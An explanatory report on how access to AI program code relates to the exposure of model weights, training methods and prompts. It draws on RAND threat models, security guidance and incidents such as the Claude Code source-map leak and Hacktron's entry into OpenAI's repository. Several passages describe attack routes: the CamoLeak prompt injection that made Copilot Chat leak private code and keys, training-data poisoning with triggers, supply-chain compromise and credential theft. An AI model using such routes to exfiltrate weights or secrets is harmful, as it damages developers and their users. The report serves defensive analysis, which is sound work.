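# Does access to AI program code expose confidential model assets?

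## Program code, model assets and three kinds of access

An AI system such as a chatbot combines program code with a trained model. Program code is ordinary software that engineers write, now often with an AI's help, to prepare data, train a model, serve it and connect it to users. The trained model is a very long list of numbers called model weights. A computer, not an engineer, sets them during training by repeatedly adjusting them until the model's outputs improve. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) are enough to run the model.

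Developers publish some of this and keep much of it secret. The confidential assets are usually the weights, the training data, the methods that make training work well, the system prompts (standing instructions that a developer puts in front of a conversation) and whatever users have typed or uploaded. A leaked repository (a store of code and its history) often doesn't expose all of these assets, though it can look that way because program code handles all of them. How much a person gets from the code depends on where each asset is stored and on whether that person can read, change or run the code.

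### The parts of the code and where the assets sit

Data-preparation code collects text, images and other material, removes duplicates and junk, and converts the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Training code produces the weights. Serving code loads the finished weights onto the machines that answer users, then passes users' questions to the model and returns its answers. The user runs a client program, such as a phone app, or an agent program, which lets the model open files or run commands. All of these rely on dependencies, meaning outside software that a program downloads and runs as part of itself.

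Normally, none of this code contains the weights. They are stored as files in a data centre, and the serving machines hold a copy in memory while they run. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that some weights are still stored on researchers' own laptops.

Training code is used to produce a model's weights but does not contain them. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) note that source code defines a model's architecture but that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. A thief who had only the code would still need the data and computing power to repeat the training. In its study of weight security, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported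 training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Training data is also kept in storage. It is less exclusive than the weights because, as RAND points out, developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. But the data-preparation code may well contain the choice of sources and the rules for filtering them. User data is kept in databases and logs, so a copy of the serving code contains no messages, even though that code handles every message when it runs.

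System prompts and algorithmic insights are harder to classify. A system prompt is text that a developer may keep in a settings file beside the serving code or write into the client program. If it is in the client program, everyone who installs the client has a copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads at the same time.

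Booth and colleagues list separate tasks for protecting code, training data and weights. They advise developers to store weights apart from training data, to allow only indirect access to weights, and to consider barring people from the weights altogether. They also warn that AI blurs the old boundary between a system's code and its data. Their advice on secure code storage, for example, also covers model weights.

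Still, developers can release these parts separately. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure as separate items. A developer could also publish one of these and hold back the rest.

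### Reading, changing and running code

Read access is the ability to see code without changing or running it. Write access is the ability to change code, or to propose changes that others may accept. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already contrasts permission to read with permission to write. The distinction also holds in practice. After an intrusion in 2020, Microsoft (2020) reported that one compromised account had been used to view source code in a number of repositories but lacked permission to modify any of it.

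Execution access is the ability to have chosen code run on a system, with that system's permissions. This is what gets files opened.

A change to code has no effect until a computer runs it. If an intruder adds an instruction to copy the weights somewhere else, no weights leave the company unless someone accepts the change, an automated pipeline builds and installs the program, and the program starts on a machine with permission to open the weight file. The same program would fail at its first request on a laptop without that permission.

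Developers put checks between write access and execution access. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes restricted access to OpenAI's pipelines and a rule that several people must approve changes to infrastructure. But many pipelines automatically run a proposed change to test it, sometimes before any colleague has read it. If the test machine holds valuable permissions, someone with write access can use them to run code without anyone's approval.

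Execution access also doesn't require write access to the developer's own repository. Dependencies bring in code that outsiders wrote. Models now also write code that developers run during training and testing, and OpenAI requires stronger sandboxes (sealed-off environments) for such work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### A line that names a weight file

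A serving program may contain a line that gives the server, folder and file name where a weight file is stored. When the program starts, it requests that file from the storage system and presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder is allowed access. The storage system checks the credential and sends the file over an internal network. In a well-run company, the credential is not in the code but is kept in a separate service, which supplies it to the program at start-up. Maginative lists key management services of this sort among OpenAI's security measures.

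Someone who reads the line learns the location, which is slightly useful because an intruder who gets further will know where to look. But the line doesn't give the reader a credential, and the storage system would refuse a request without one. The request might not even reach the storage system, since a well-configured one accepts connections only from certain machines inside the company.

Suppose someone changes the line and gets the changed program to run on the real servers. The program already has a credential and is on the right network, so it will open whatever file the new line names, as long as its permission covers that file. The person who made the change can use the program's permission without needing to see the credential.

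A case from the 1970s has the same structure. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. This one had permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Users could give the compiler a file name for its debugging output. One user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

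The user knew the file's name but had no authority over the file. The compiler had that authority, and could not distinguish its own permission from the user's. Hardy's user destroyed data rather than stealing it, but a program with permission to read data can be misused in the same way to reveal it. The user did this through an input, without changing the compiler's code. A flaw in serving code can therefore give an outsider some of the power that changing the code would give.

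What the borrower gets depends on which files the program has permission to read and whether it can send their contents out. If the program may read only one weight file, a line of code that names any other file will fail, but if it may read the whole store, the borrower can reach every model there. The usual advice, which Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its job requires. Even after the altered program opens a file inside the data centre, it must still send the contents to the thief. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word confinement for letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them. OpenAI has described similar network controls, meant to prevent one compromised workload from giving, by itself, unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks.

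In the example, reading the line would be enough to gain access if it contained the credential as well as the location. The security company Wiz found a public repository in which Microsoft researchers told users to download a model file from a link that contained an access token. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token gave full control over a storage account, so anyone with the link could view, delete or overwrite the files in it.

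### How large the assets are

Weights, code and insights differ enormously in size, which affects how easily someone could get each out of a building. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A large company's code may fill a few gigabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say insights range from a few lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) to training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines. The table gives some round figures, assuming 40 bytes per line of code.

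| Item | Assumption | Size | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 trillion numbers, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | About 44 hours |
| A large company's code | 50 million lines | 2 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes |
| One training pipeline | 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | Under a fifth of a second |
| A compact insight | 10 lines | 400 bytes | No noticeable time |

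Weight files can be smaller than the two-byte rule suggests. When Kimi K3 was released, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes. This is a little over half a byte per parameter, so Moonshot must store most of the numbers in a compressed form. The file is still hundreds of times larger than the 2 gigabytes of code in the table.

This difference affects how well an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, protects each asset. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, 2 terabytes of weights would take 200 days to get out, but the company's entire code could leave on the first day. No such cap would stop someone from taking ten lines of code. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise and which many more people need to know. The asset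 that is easiest to take is therefore also the one most likely to be in the code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The question of whether a system can stay safe when outsiders know how it works is much older than AI. In January 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article in a French army journal. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble. In the modern version, according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must lie "in the choice of its keys only", and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The principle does not require anyone to publish how a system works.

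Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. If too many people held the secret material, any engagement that one of them fought in could compromise it, even without treachery. By "secret" he meant the tables, code dictionaries and machines that an army had to give its officers, and he explicitly excluded the key. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

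The principle works well for code that guards something. The entire serving program in the example can be public without exposing the weights, provided the credential is stored elsewhere and the code has no serious flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers as "open design", which holds that protection should depend on keys or passwords and not on attackers' ignorance (passage reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). After the intrusion into its systems, Microsoft likewise said that its threat models assume attackers know the source code. Some AI services go further and publish the code, with attestation (signed evidence from hardware of exactly which software a machine is running) so that outsiders can check it.

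In a footnote to the same passage, Saltzer and Schroeder noted the view that a secret design is still worth having because it makes an attack harder and, especially, more likely to be detected. Booth and colleagues likewise say that keeping code private may make it slower or harder for attackers to find vulnerabilities. This seems right, since reading code can help an attacker find a flaw, and a flaw can lead to execution access. But weights are poorly protected if their safety depends on nobody having read the code, because many employees and contractors read it every day.

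The principle fits much less well when the code contains the secret. SC Magazine's *Microsoft doesn't treat its source code like a trade secret* pointed out, in response to Microsoft's position, that source code can hold keys and unique algorithms. Keys and algorithms call for different remedies, and another of Kerckhoffs's requirements helps explain why. He asked that correspondents be able to change the key at will, a condition that Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people too often forget. A credential in code meets this condition because the developer can cancel it, issue a new one and store the new one elsewhere. The old line of code is then harmless, though the change can't undo any copying a thief has already done.

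Once a competitor has read how a training method works, the developer cannot revoke that knowledge or replace the method with an equivalent secret. The developer also cannot keep the method out of the code, because the code has to carry it out. Stolen weights cannot be revoked either, but weights can be stored outside the repository. Kerckhoffs's solution when too many people knew a secret was to design a system that did not need it. That does not work for a training method whose whole value lies in others not having it, so the developer has to limit who sees the code.

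## What expert threat models predict

Limiting who sees the code is one of many defences, and security planners use threat models to decide how much each is worth. A threat model lists the ways an attacker could reach an asset and estimates who could manage each of them. RAND's 2024 threat model for model weights lists 38 attack vectors (methods of getting at an asset) in nine categories, which range from exploiting software flaws and stealing credentials to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also for RAND, extended this work to algorithmic insights and listed 44 vectors in the same nine categories.

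By their count, 38 of the 44 come from the earlier list and six are new. Five of the new ones concern people and places: former employees, conversations that draw secrets out of staff, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later copies or leaks secrets when given a trigger. Not all of the 38 have a clear match in the earlier list. Leaks through coding assistants, for example, are counted as inherited, but the 2024 list has no such entry.

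Both studies sort attackers into the same five levels, according to what they can spend on one operation.

| Attacker level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million |
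| 5 | 1,000 specialists with a leading state's support | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An insider usually has much less money and skill than a level 3 criminal group, but makes up for it with access. Each attacker level has a matching security level that would probably stop those attackers. For level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations at that level. Insights and weights have separate security levels, so a company could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

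In its 2024 study, RAND called the secrecy of source code crucial to an AI system's overall security but left it out of scope. The study treated code mainly as a route to the weights. In the view of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the code can also contain the information a thief wants, so a developer has to protect it for its contents as well as to protect the weights.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

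Developers can restrict where weights are stored and how easily they can be copied. From level 2 upwards, RAND expects them to keep weights on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' own devices. At level 3, even authorised staff reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. This is practical because most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole weight file. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave.

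Insights can't be confined in this way because a training recipe exists in several forms at once. A thief could copy the code, steal a document or get a developer to talk about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that workshop participants thought some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture most current language models use.

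The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief differently. Someone who steals weights can use the model immediately. According to RAND, the thief needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Someone who steals a training method has no model yet, and without computing power, data and skilled engineers they may have to sell the method to someone better equipped. But a method can improve every model its new owner trains, while stolen weights are a copy of one model that will eventually be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who obtained this technique before its publication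 could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement halves three times in two years, so a developer whose methods are two years old needs about eight times as much computing power to get the same result. Stolen code could close part of that gap. However, the estimate covers the whole field's progress, much of which researchers published, so it probably overstates how much computing power one company's secrets would save.

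Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that secured its training code could still lose some of those methods if its weights were stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat their measures as additions to weight security.

### Routes that pass through code

Exposed credentials are the clearest case, because a key left in a code file lets anyone who reads the file log in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2024 study's finding that 5.5 in every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on GitHub, a website where developers store code, contain unprotected secrets. They expect the problem to be extensive in AI research because the work involves so many keys and access tokens. Attackers can also automate the search. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists a malicious program called Shai-Hulud that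 collected cloud credentials from configuration files on victims' machines.

Flaws in machine-learning software can let an attacker run code on the machines that train or serve a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suspect that AI infrastructure is more vulnerable than other kinds because it is new. They think attacking it may take less skill at exploiting software flaws but more knowledge of machine learning. Real cases are still scarce, but they warn that this should not reassure anyone. Some models can also run code as part of answering a question. A user who has seen none of the developer's code may be able to use a cleverly worded prompt to make such a model run something the developer never intended.

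A coding assistant can leak code to people who have no permission to read it. If a company trains an assistant on all its repositories, or lets it search them, an engineer on one team may receive suggestions that contain another team's secret method. Like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, the assistant has wider permissions than the person using it. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat give away source code and keys from a victim's private repositories. At insight level 4, developers working on sensitive methods don't use assistants that send data to an outside company.

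An attacker can get code into a developer's systems through a dependency, by altering a package that developers already trust. The code runs when they install or use the package, as happened to some users of the machine-learning library PyTorch in December 2022. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the automated systems that build and test software especially sensitive, because these contain research code and may have broad access to other systems. Even downloading a stranger's repository carries some risk, because a flaw in the version-control software could let code run during the download. From insight level 3 onward, developers therefore download unknown code in a separate environment, review each dependency and lock its version so that it can't change without their noticing.

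The experts did not think all of these routes required much skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name five vectors as examples of those that the experts rated feasible even for level 1 attackers:

- exposed credentials
- misconfigured systems
- risks from former employees
- social engineering, which means tricking staff into helping
- compromise of the software supply chain

These attacks work mostly because of defenders' mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need to be sophisticated. Attacks through software dependencies scored highly for attackers at every level. Tampering with hardware on its way to a company was much harder for attackers at levels 1 and 2.

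An amateur with $1,000 and a few days could use at least two of the four routes through code. The named examples don't include flaws in machine-learning software or leaks through coding assistants, but that doesn't mean the experts ruled them out for amateurs. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix has no table of them, so readers can't tell how close the other vectors came.

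An attacker can poison a public package or find a key in a public file without reading any of the developer's private code. Keeping the repository private would not stop either attack, though it would help if the key were in that repository.

### How the experts arrived at their ratings

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six national security officials. It showed them draft feasibility scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high), collected their objections and then held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

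Each score was a rough estimate of the likelihood that a single operation by an attacker of a given level would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeded if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged on a two-way scale whether each kind of attacker could carry out each attack, and the researchers combined these answers into scores from 1 to 5. They also asked the experts how well defences would work, and in effect subtracted one judgment from the other to get "gap scores", which showed where a draft security level was too weak or too strong. Eight experts explained the reasoning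 in 45-minute interviews.

A score built from binary answers mainly measures agreement. If all 20 experts thought an attack was barely feasible, it would presumably score as high as one they all considered easy. The high scores for supply-chain attacks therefore show that most of the experts believed amateurs could carry them out, but the scores don't measure how often those attacks would succeed.

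Eight of the panel's participants came from security engineering or security leadership, and three specialised in human intelligence attacks, which work through people. Only one specialised in supply-chain attacks and only one in AI research. The ratings of routes through code therefore came mostly from people with general security experience. That experience may be enough for judging the risk from exposed passwords, which are a problem everywhere, but it is less useful for judging flaws specific to AI software. In the 2024 study, most experts agreed that they were very uncertain about the AI-specific vectors.

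The findings about weak attackers deserve more trust than those about strong ones. RAND's experts disagreed little about ordinary digital attacks, and their views were closer together for levels 1 to 3 than for levels 4 and 5. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so estimates for the strongest attackers may be too low.

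Even a correct score for one attack doesn't measure a company's overall risk, because real attackers combine several vectors and can try repeatedly. An attack that works once in 50 attempts has about an 87 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts matter most for level 1, since amateurs far outnumber intelligence agencies.

The ratings also date from May 2025, and an amateur with a capable AI model may now be able to do things the experts would have expected only from a professional. In both studies, the experts rated attackers by their resources and did not compare attackers who had read the company's code with otherwise identical attackers who had not, so any conclusion about the value of keeping code secret has to be inferred from the kinds of attack they described and the defences they recommended.

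### What official guidance asks developers to protect

Governments distinguish between confidentiality (keeping outsiders from reading something) and integrity (keeping them from altering it). A developer can want one without the other. For example, an open-source project has no secret code, but its users still need to know that nobody has tampered with it.

Booth and colleagues wrote their guide for the US standards agency NIST as a starting point for planning, not a checklist. It leaves developers to decide whether to keep code secret, protect it from unauthorised changes, or do both. Its advice on code storage covers any part of an AI model that needs its "confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability protected". Because of the "and/or", a company can publish its training code and still follow the advice, as long as it guards the code against unauthorised changes.

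Booth and colleagues also explain why integrity is easier to protect in code than in weights. Developers can track each version of the source code and rebuild the same program from it, but it is hard to keep a complete record of the data and processing that went into the weights. They tell developers to document whatever their secure practices can't cover, and to check all code for vulnerabilities before using it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

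The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and puts the emphasis elsewhere. It names training data and model weights as assets that could be confidential and requires "proportionate protections" for them. It doesn't say the same of source code. Its requirements for software are mostly about control and integrity:

- Developers track, authenticate and secure their assets and manage their versions.
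- They choose suitable access controls for models, data and training pipelines.
- They follow secure supply-chain processes.
- When they give model components to others, they publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

This doesn't mean that the UK government thinks developers should publish their code. It wrote the document as an addendum to a general code of practice for software, and a requirement to "secure" assets can include keeping them private. It also wants development and model tuning done in separate environments that follow the principle of least privilege, with non-public training data kept only in training and development environments. An intruder who could run code in those environments might reach the data even if the training code were public.

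Neither document says developers must keep training code secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't either, since they take no position on which insights a company should share. They describe what it would take to protect a method once a company has decided it is worth protecting.

### Whether secrecy matters less than access

For weights, the two threat models largely support the argument that keeping code secret matters less than controlling who can change or run it. At level 3, RAND wants companies to hire an elite outside team to attack their systems, with access to the design and the code. It also tells defenders to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying the system than its developers have. A defence that passes such a test depends on having few people with access to the weights, an interface that resists copying and two independent layers of security, rather than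 on secret code.

Keeping code secret may still slow an attacker's search for flaws. But RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd's view that, with a persistent attacker, the exposed part of a system is itself the vulnerability and "finding a bug there is just a detail". On this view, secrecy mostly delays the attacker. Reducing the amount of code that can access the weights protects them more, because it leaves fewer flaws to find.

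The argument is much weaker for algorithmic insights, because a person who reads the code for a secret training method already has the method. Execution access matters here mostly because it gives an intruder another way to read such secrets. Running code on a researcher's laptop may be only the first step towards the weights, but the laptop may already hold the whole method.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a fictional company where Dr. Chen, who works on training data, asks a colleague on another team how a secret training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. An attacker who gets into any of those people's accounts can now take the recipe, which is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs.

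At insight level 1 the company has good logins and encryption, but any employee can still read the recipe in the other team's repository, so an attacker needs only one stolen password to get it. At level 2 the other team shares only a summary with Chen. At level 3 the company puts the recipe in a compartment with a codename and logs every transfer out of the compartment. At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and an attacker who controls all of the data team's servers still can't read the recipe. By level 5 the two teams work in separate secure buildings, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

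These steps all restrict who can read the code, which hardly matters for the weights if the company has stored them properly. But restricting access to code isn't enough to keep methods secret. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, including employees who reveal something by accident. A researcher who leaves for a competitor still takes the idea along, even without any files. Outsiders can also work out some methods from a product's behaviour. Some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, so keeping them secret for years would protect very little.

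Compartments can also hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts disagreed sharply about measures that would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but differed over whether the benefits would justify the cost in a particular company.

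## Incidents in which source code leaked or was read

The RAND ratings are estimates, and real incidents are a partial check on them. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant. In July 2026 security researchers got into OpenAI's main internal repository. Between 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer copied files about the company's AI supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Nobody has reported that model weights leaked in any of these cases, but the evidence that they didn't is much better in some cases than in others.

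### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is an agent program that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, while the Claude model that directs it stays on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

Anthropic's engineers write the program in TypeScript, with readable names, comments and separate files for separate jobs. Before a release, a tool called a bundler packs this code into a form that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a file that links each part of the packed program to the original code so that engineers can trace an error to the line that caused it. A source map often includes the complete original code, so a company that wants to keep its code closed has to leave the map out of the release.

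Anthropic left a 59.8-megabyte file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. TechSpot reported that anyone could use the file to rebuild roughly 512,000 lines of the tool's source code. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) put the number of source files at 1,906. The leaked file came with the ordinary download, so no one had to break into a system to get it.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, noticed the leak. According to VentureBeat (2026), Shou had announced it on X, with a link to a copy, by 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time on March 31. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the release to March 30, but the difference may only reflect time zones. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but by then developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub.

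The code contained prompts, which the client program sends to the model along with a user's request. These were already readable in the bundled code, because a bundler can shorten variable names but has to leave the wording of prompts intact. The source map made the prompts easier to find and restored the names, comments and file structure that show what each part of the code is for.

Readers also found features that Anthropic had not announced. *Inside Claude Code* names two, Kairos and autoDream. Developers who read the code described Kairos as a mode in which the assistant keeps working in the background, and autoDream as a process that tidies the assistant's stored notes while the user is away. Competitors can learn from code for an unfinished feature what a company is trying, though the company may never release the feature.

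The rest was product design, covering how the program offers tools to the model, what it remembers between sessions and when it stops to ask the user's permission. VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" and noted Anthropic's reported annualized revenue of $19 billion. That may be a little strong. A competitor could learn how a very successful coding agent works, and some of this would count as algorithmic insight, since good agent design makes a model more useful. But the leaked code runs the client and does not train Claude, and anyone who runs a copy still needs an account with Anthropic or some other model to connect it to.

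In an emailed statement that TechSpot printed, Anthropic said the release had included "some internal source code", that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and that the cause was human error in packaging. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) described the exposed material as the tool's full source code, which is more than "some" suggests. The statement about credentials matters more than the amount of code, because published code often contains working keys.

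Unusually, outsiders can check most of Anthropic's statement. Thousands of people have the files, and someone would probably have reported a live key or a customer's records if the files had contained any. The statement as printed doesn't cover weights, but the file was far too small to hold a large model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up more than 33,000 times as much space.

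Anthropic also said that this was "not a security breach". That is right in the sense that nobody broke in, but confidential code became public and will stay public. It also wasn't the first time. NDTV reported a similar exposure of Claude Code in 2025, which Anthropic fixed before the same problem returned in version 2.1.88. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak came just days after Anthropic had accidentally revealed an upcoming model called Mythos. RAND's experts thought that an amateur could exploit misconfigured systems, and in this case an intern at an unrelated company only had to look inside a public package to find the code.

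The aftermath is less well documented. pete-builds (2026), a personal web page and therefore a weaker source than the news reports, lists more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests against copies on GitHub. It also describes developers translating the code into other programming languages to get around those requests, and criminals using the publicity to spread malware. The malware attacks didn't depend on anything in the leaked code.

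The same page reports that within days the security company Adversa AI found a serious flaw in Claude Code's safety checks. The leak may have helped, since readable code makes flaws easier to find. But it's hard to say how much, because the packed program was already on every user's computer, where researchers could study it.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's main repository

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company that looks for flaws in widely used software, reached OpenAI's private code. The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, published the post under their online handles in September 2026.

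Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the work to June 23 and 24, almost certainly a mistake for July. Hacktron's post dates the start of the research to July 23 and the break-in to July 25, with an hour-by-hour timeline for July 25. Two Chinese reports also give July.

The researchers began at OpenAI's public forum, which runs on software from an outside company, Discourse. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they used a flaw in one of Discourse's dependencies to run code on the forum's server. According to Deutscher, the dependency's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let the researchers take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including some OpenAI employees. One employee had connected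 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub repositories. The researchers could use that employee's access to the code through the ChatGPT account.

Because of the sign-in mistake, login tokens from the forum also worked elsewhere. The researchers, who could run code on the forum server, used those tokens to read an important repository without needing a flaw in the repository itself. Without the mistake, the server would have held nothing that a thief of AI secrets would want.

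This test was only partly authorised, though several reports call it an authorised test. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), does so because the researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for the flaw on OpenAI's side, but Hacktron's post quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "explicitly excluded" testing against the forum from the programme.

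#### What the repository held

The researchers had reached a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that it contains the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. According to 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Journal's article, they also said that the repository *should* not contain weights. Yicai omits the "should", as does 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, which makes the sources sound slightly more certain than they were.

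The statement came from anonymous sources, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check it. It is still plausible, because code repositories are built for text that many people edit, and they handle files of several terabytes badly.

If the claim is true, the break-in fits the pattern that the threat models predict. Read access to the code would have let the researchers see OpenAI's methods but not its weights, which were stored elsewhere. Hacktron says the employee accounts might also have given them access to email and the messaging service Slack.

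#### What the researchers read

Accounts conflict on whether the researchers read source code. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, writes that they stopped short of doing so. The Wallstreetcn article states that they read files in the repository through ChatGPT. Yicai says only that they were able to read some of the files. Hacktron says its team wanted to prove its access without learning anything sensitive, so the team used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change.

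That change was an edit to a documentation file. According to Wallstreetcn, it would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" ("PoC" means proof of concept) and links to the researchers' social media accounts. An agent normally has to open a file to edit it, so the researchers quite possibly read a file or two but no source code. In that case, Plumb and the Journal could both be right.

OpenAI reviewed its GitHub records and reported "limited reads", but two news reports describe these differently. 中新经纬 reported that someone had made limited reads of the private repositories' metadata (information about the files, such as names and dates) and of code changes. Yicai reported limited reads of metadata and code, as well as some changes to code. Only Yicai explicitly reported that someone read code. The difference probably comes from translating one ambiguous English sentence.

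The timeline also doesn't settle whether Hacktron copied the code. Hacktron sent its first report to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on July 25, before it had touched the repository. Between 13:30 and 15:30, it took over the employee's account and proposed the change, and then it stopped. Two hours is ample time to copy a large company's entire code, so readers have to rely on the researchers' restraint and on OpenAI's logs.

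OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. Yicai reports that the company also limited what the forum's login tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. These steps closed the route but could not have undone any copying by others before the fix.

The effort was small by the standards of the threat models. Hacktron's three-person team went from its first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours, or at most nine days of work in total. RAND allows its level 2 attacker several weeks. This comparison somewhat understates what the attack required, because the team had special skills and had already spent some time studying AI companies. The team also had AI models that RAND's experts did not have in mind in 2024. Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the team in the Wallstreetcn article as three ordinary people with subscriptions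 to Claude and Codex.

### From a proposed change to running code

Hacktron had read access and a form of write access, since it could propose a change from an employee's account. Such a proposal, which GitHub calls a pull request, does not change the main version of the code until someone merges it.

Before that, automated checks may test the change, and one or more colleagues may read it. The repository's owner can also require approval from the people responsible for that part of the code. Plumb describes these controls as standard options on GitHub, which can also block any merge until the checks have passed. Even after a merge, the new code has no effect until the company builds and installs the program.

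Nobody at OpenAI accepted Hacktron's proposal, a line of text in a documentation file that would not have run on any server even if accepted. Hacktron proved that it could put a proposal in front of reviewers under an employee's name, but it did not test whether a harmful one would have been accepted.

Code review would be a real obstacle to stealing weights this way, because the attacker would have to write a change that looked useful but did something else, and get it past a reviewer. Such a change could still get through. Hacktron's pull request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in one series, so the repository has had more than a million of the two combined, and people reviewing that much material will sometimes hurry. A request from a real employee's account also looks like a colleague's work.

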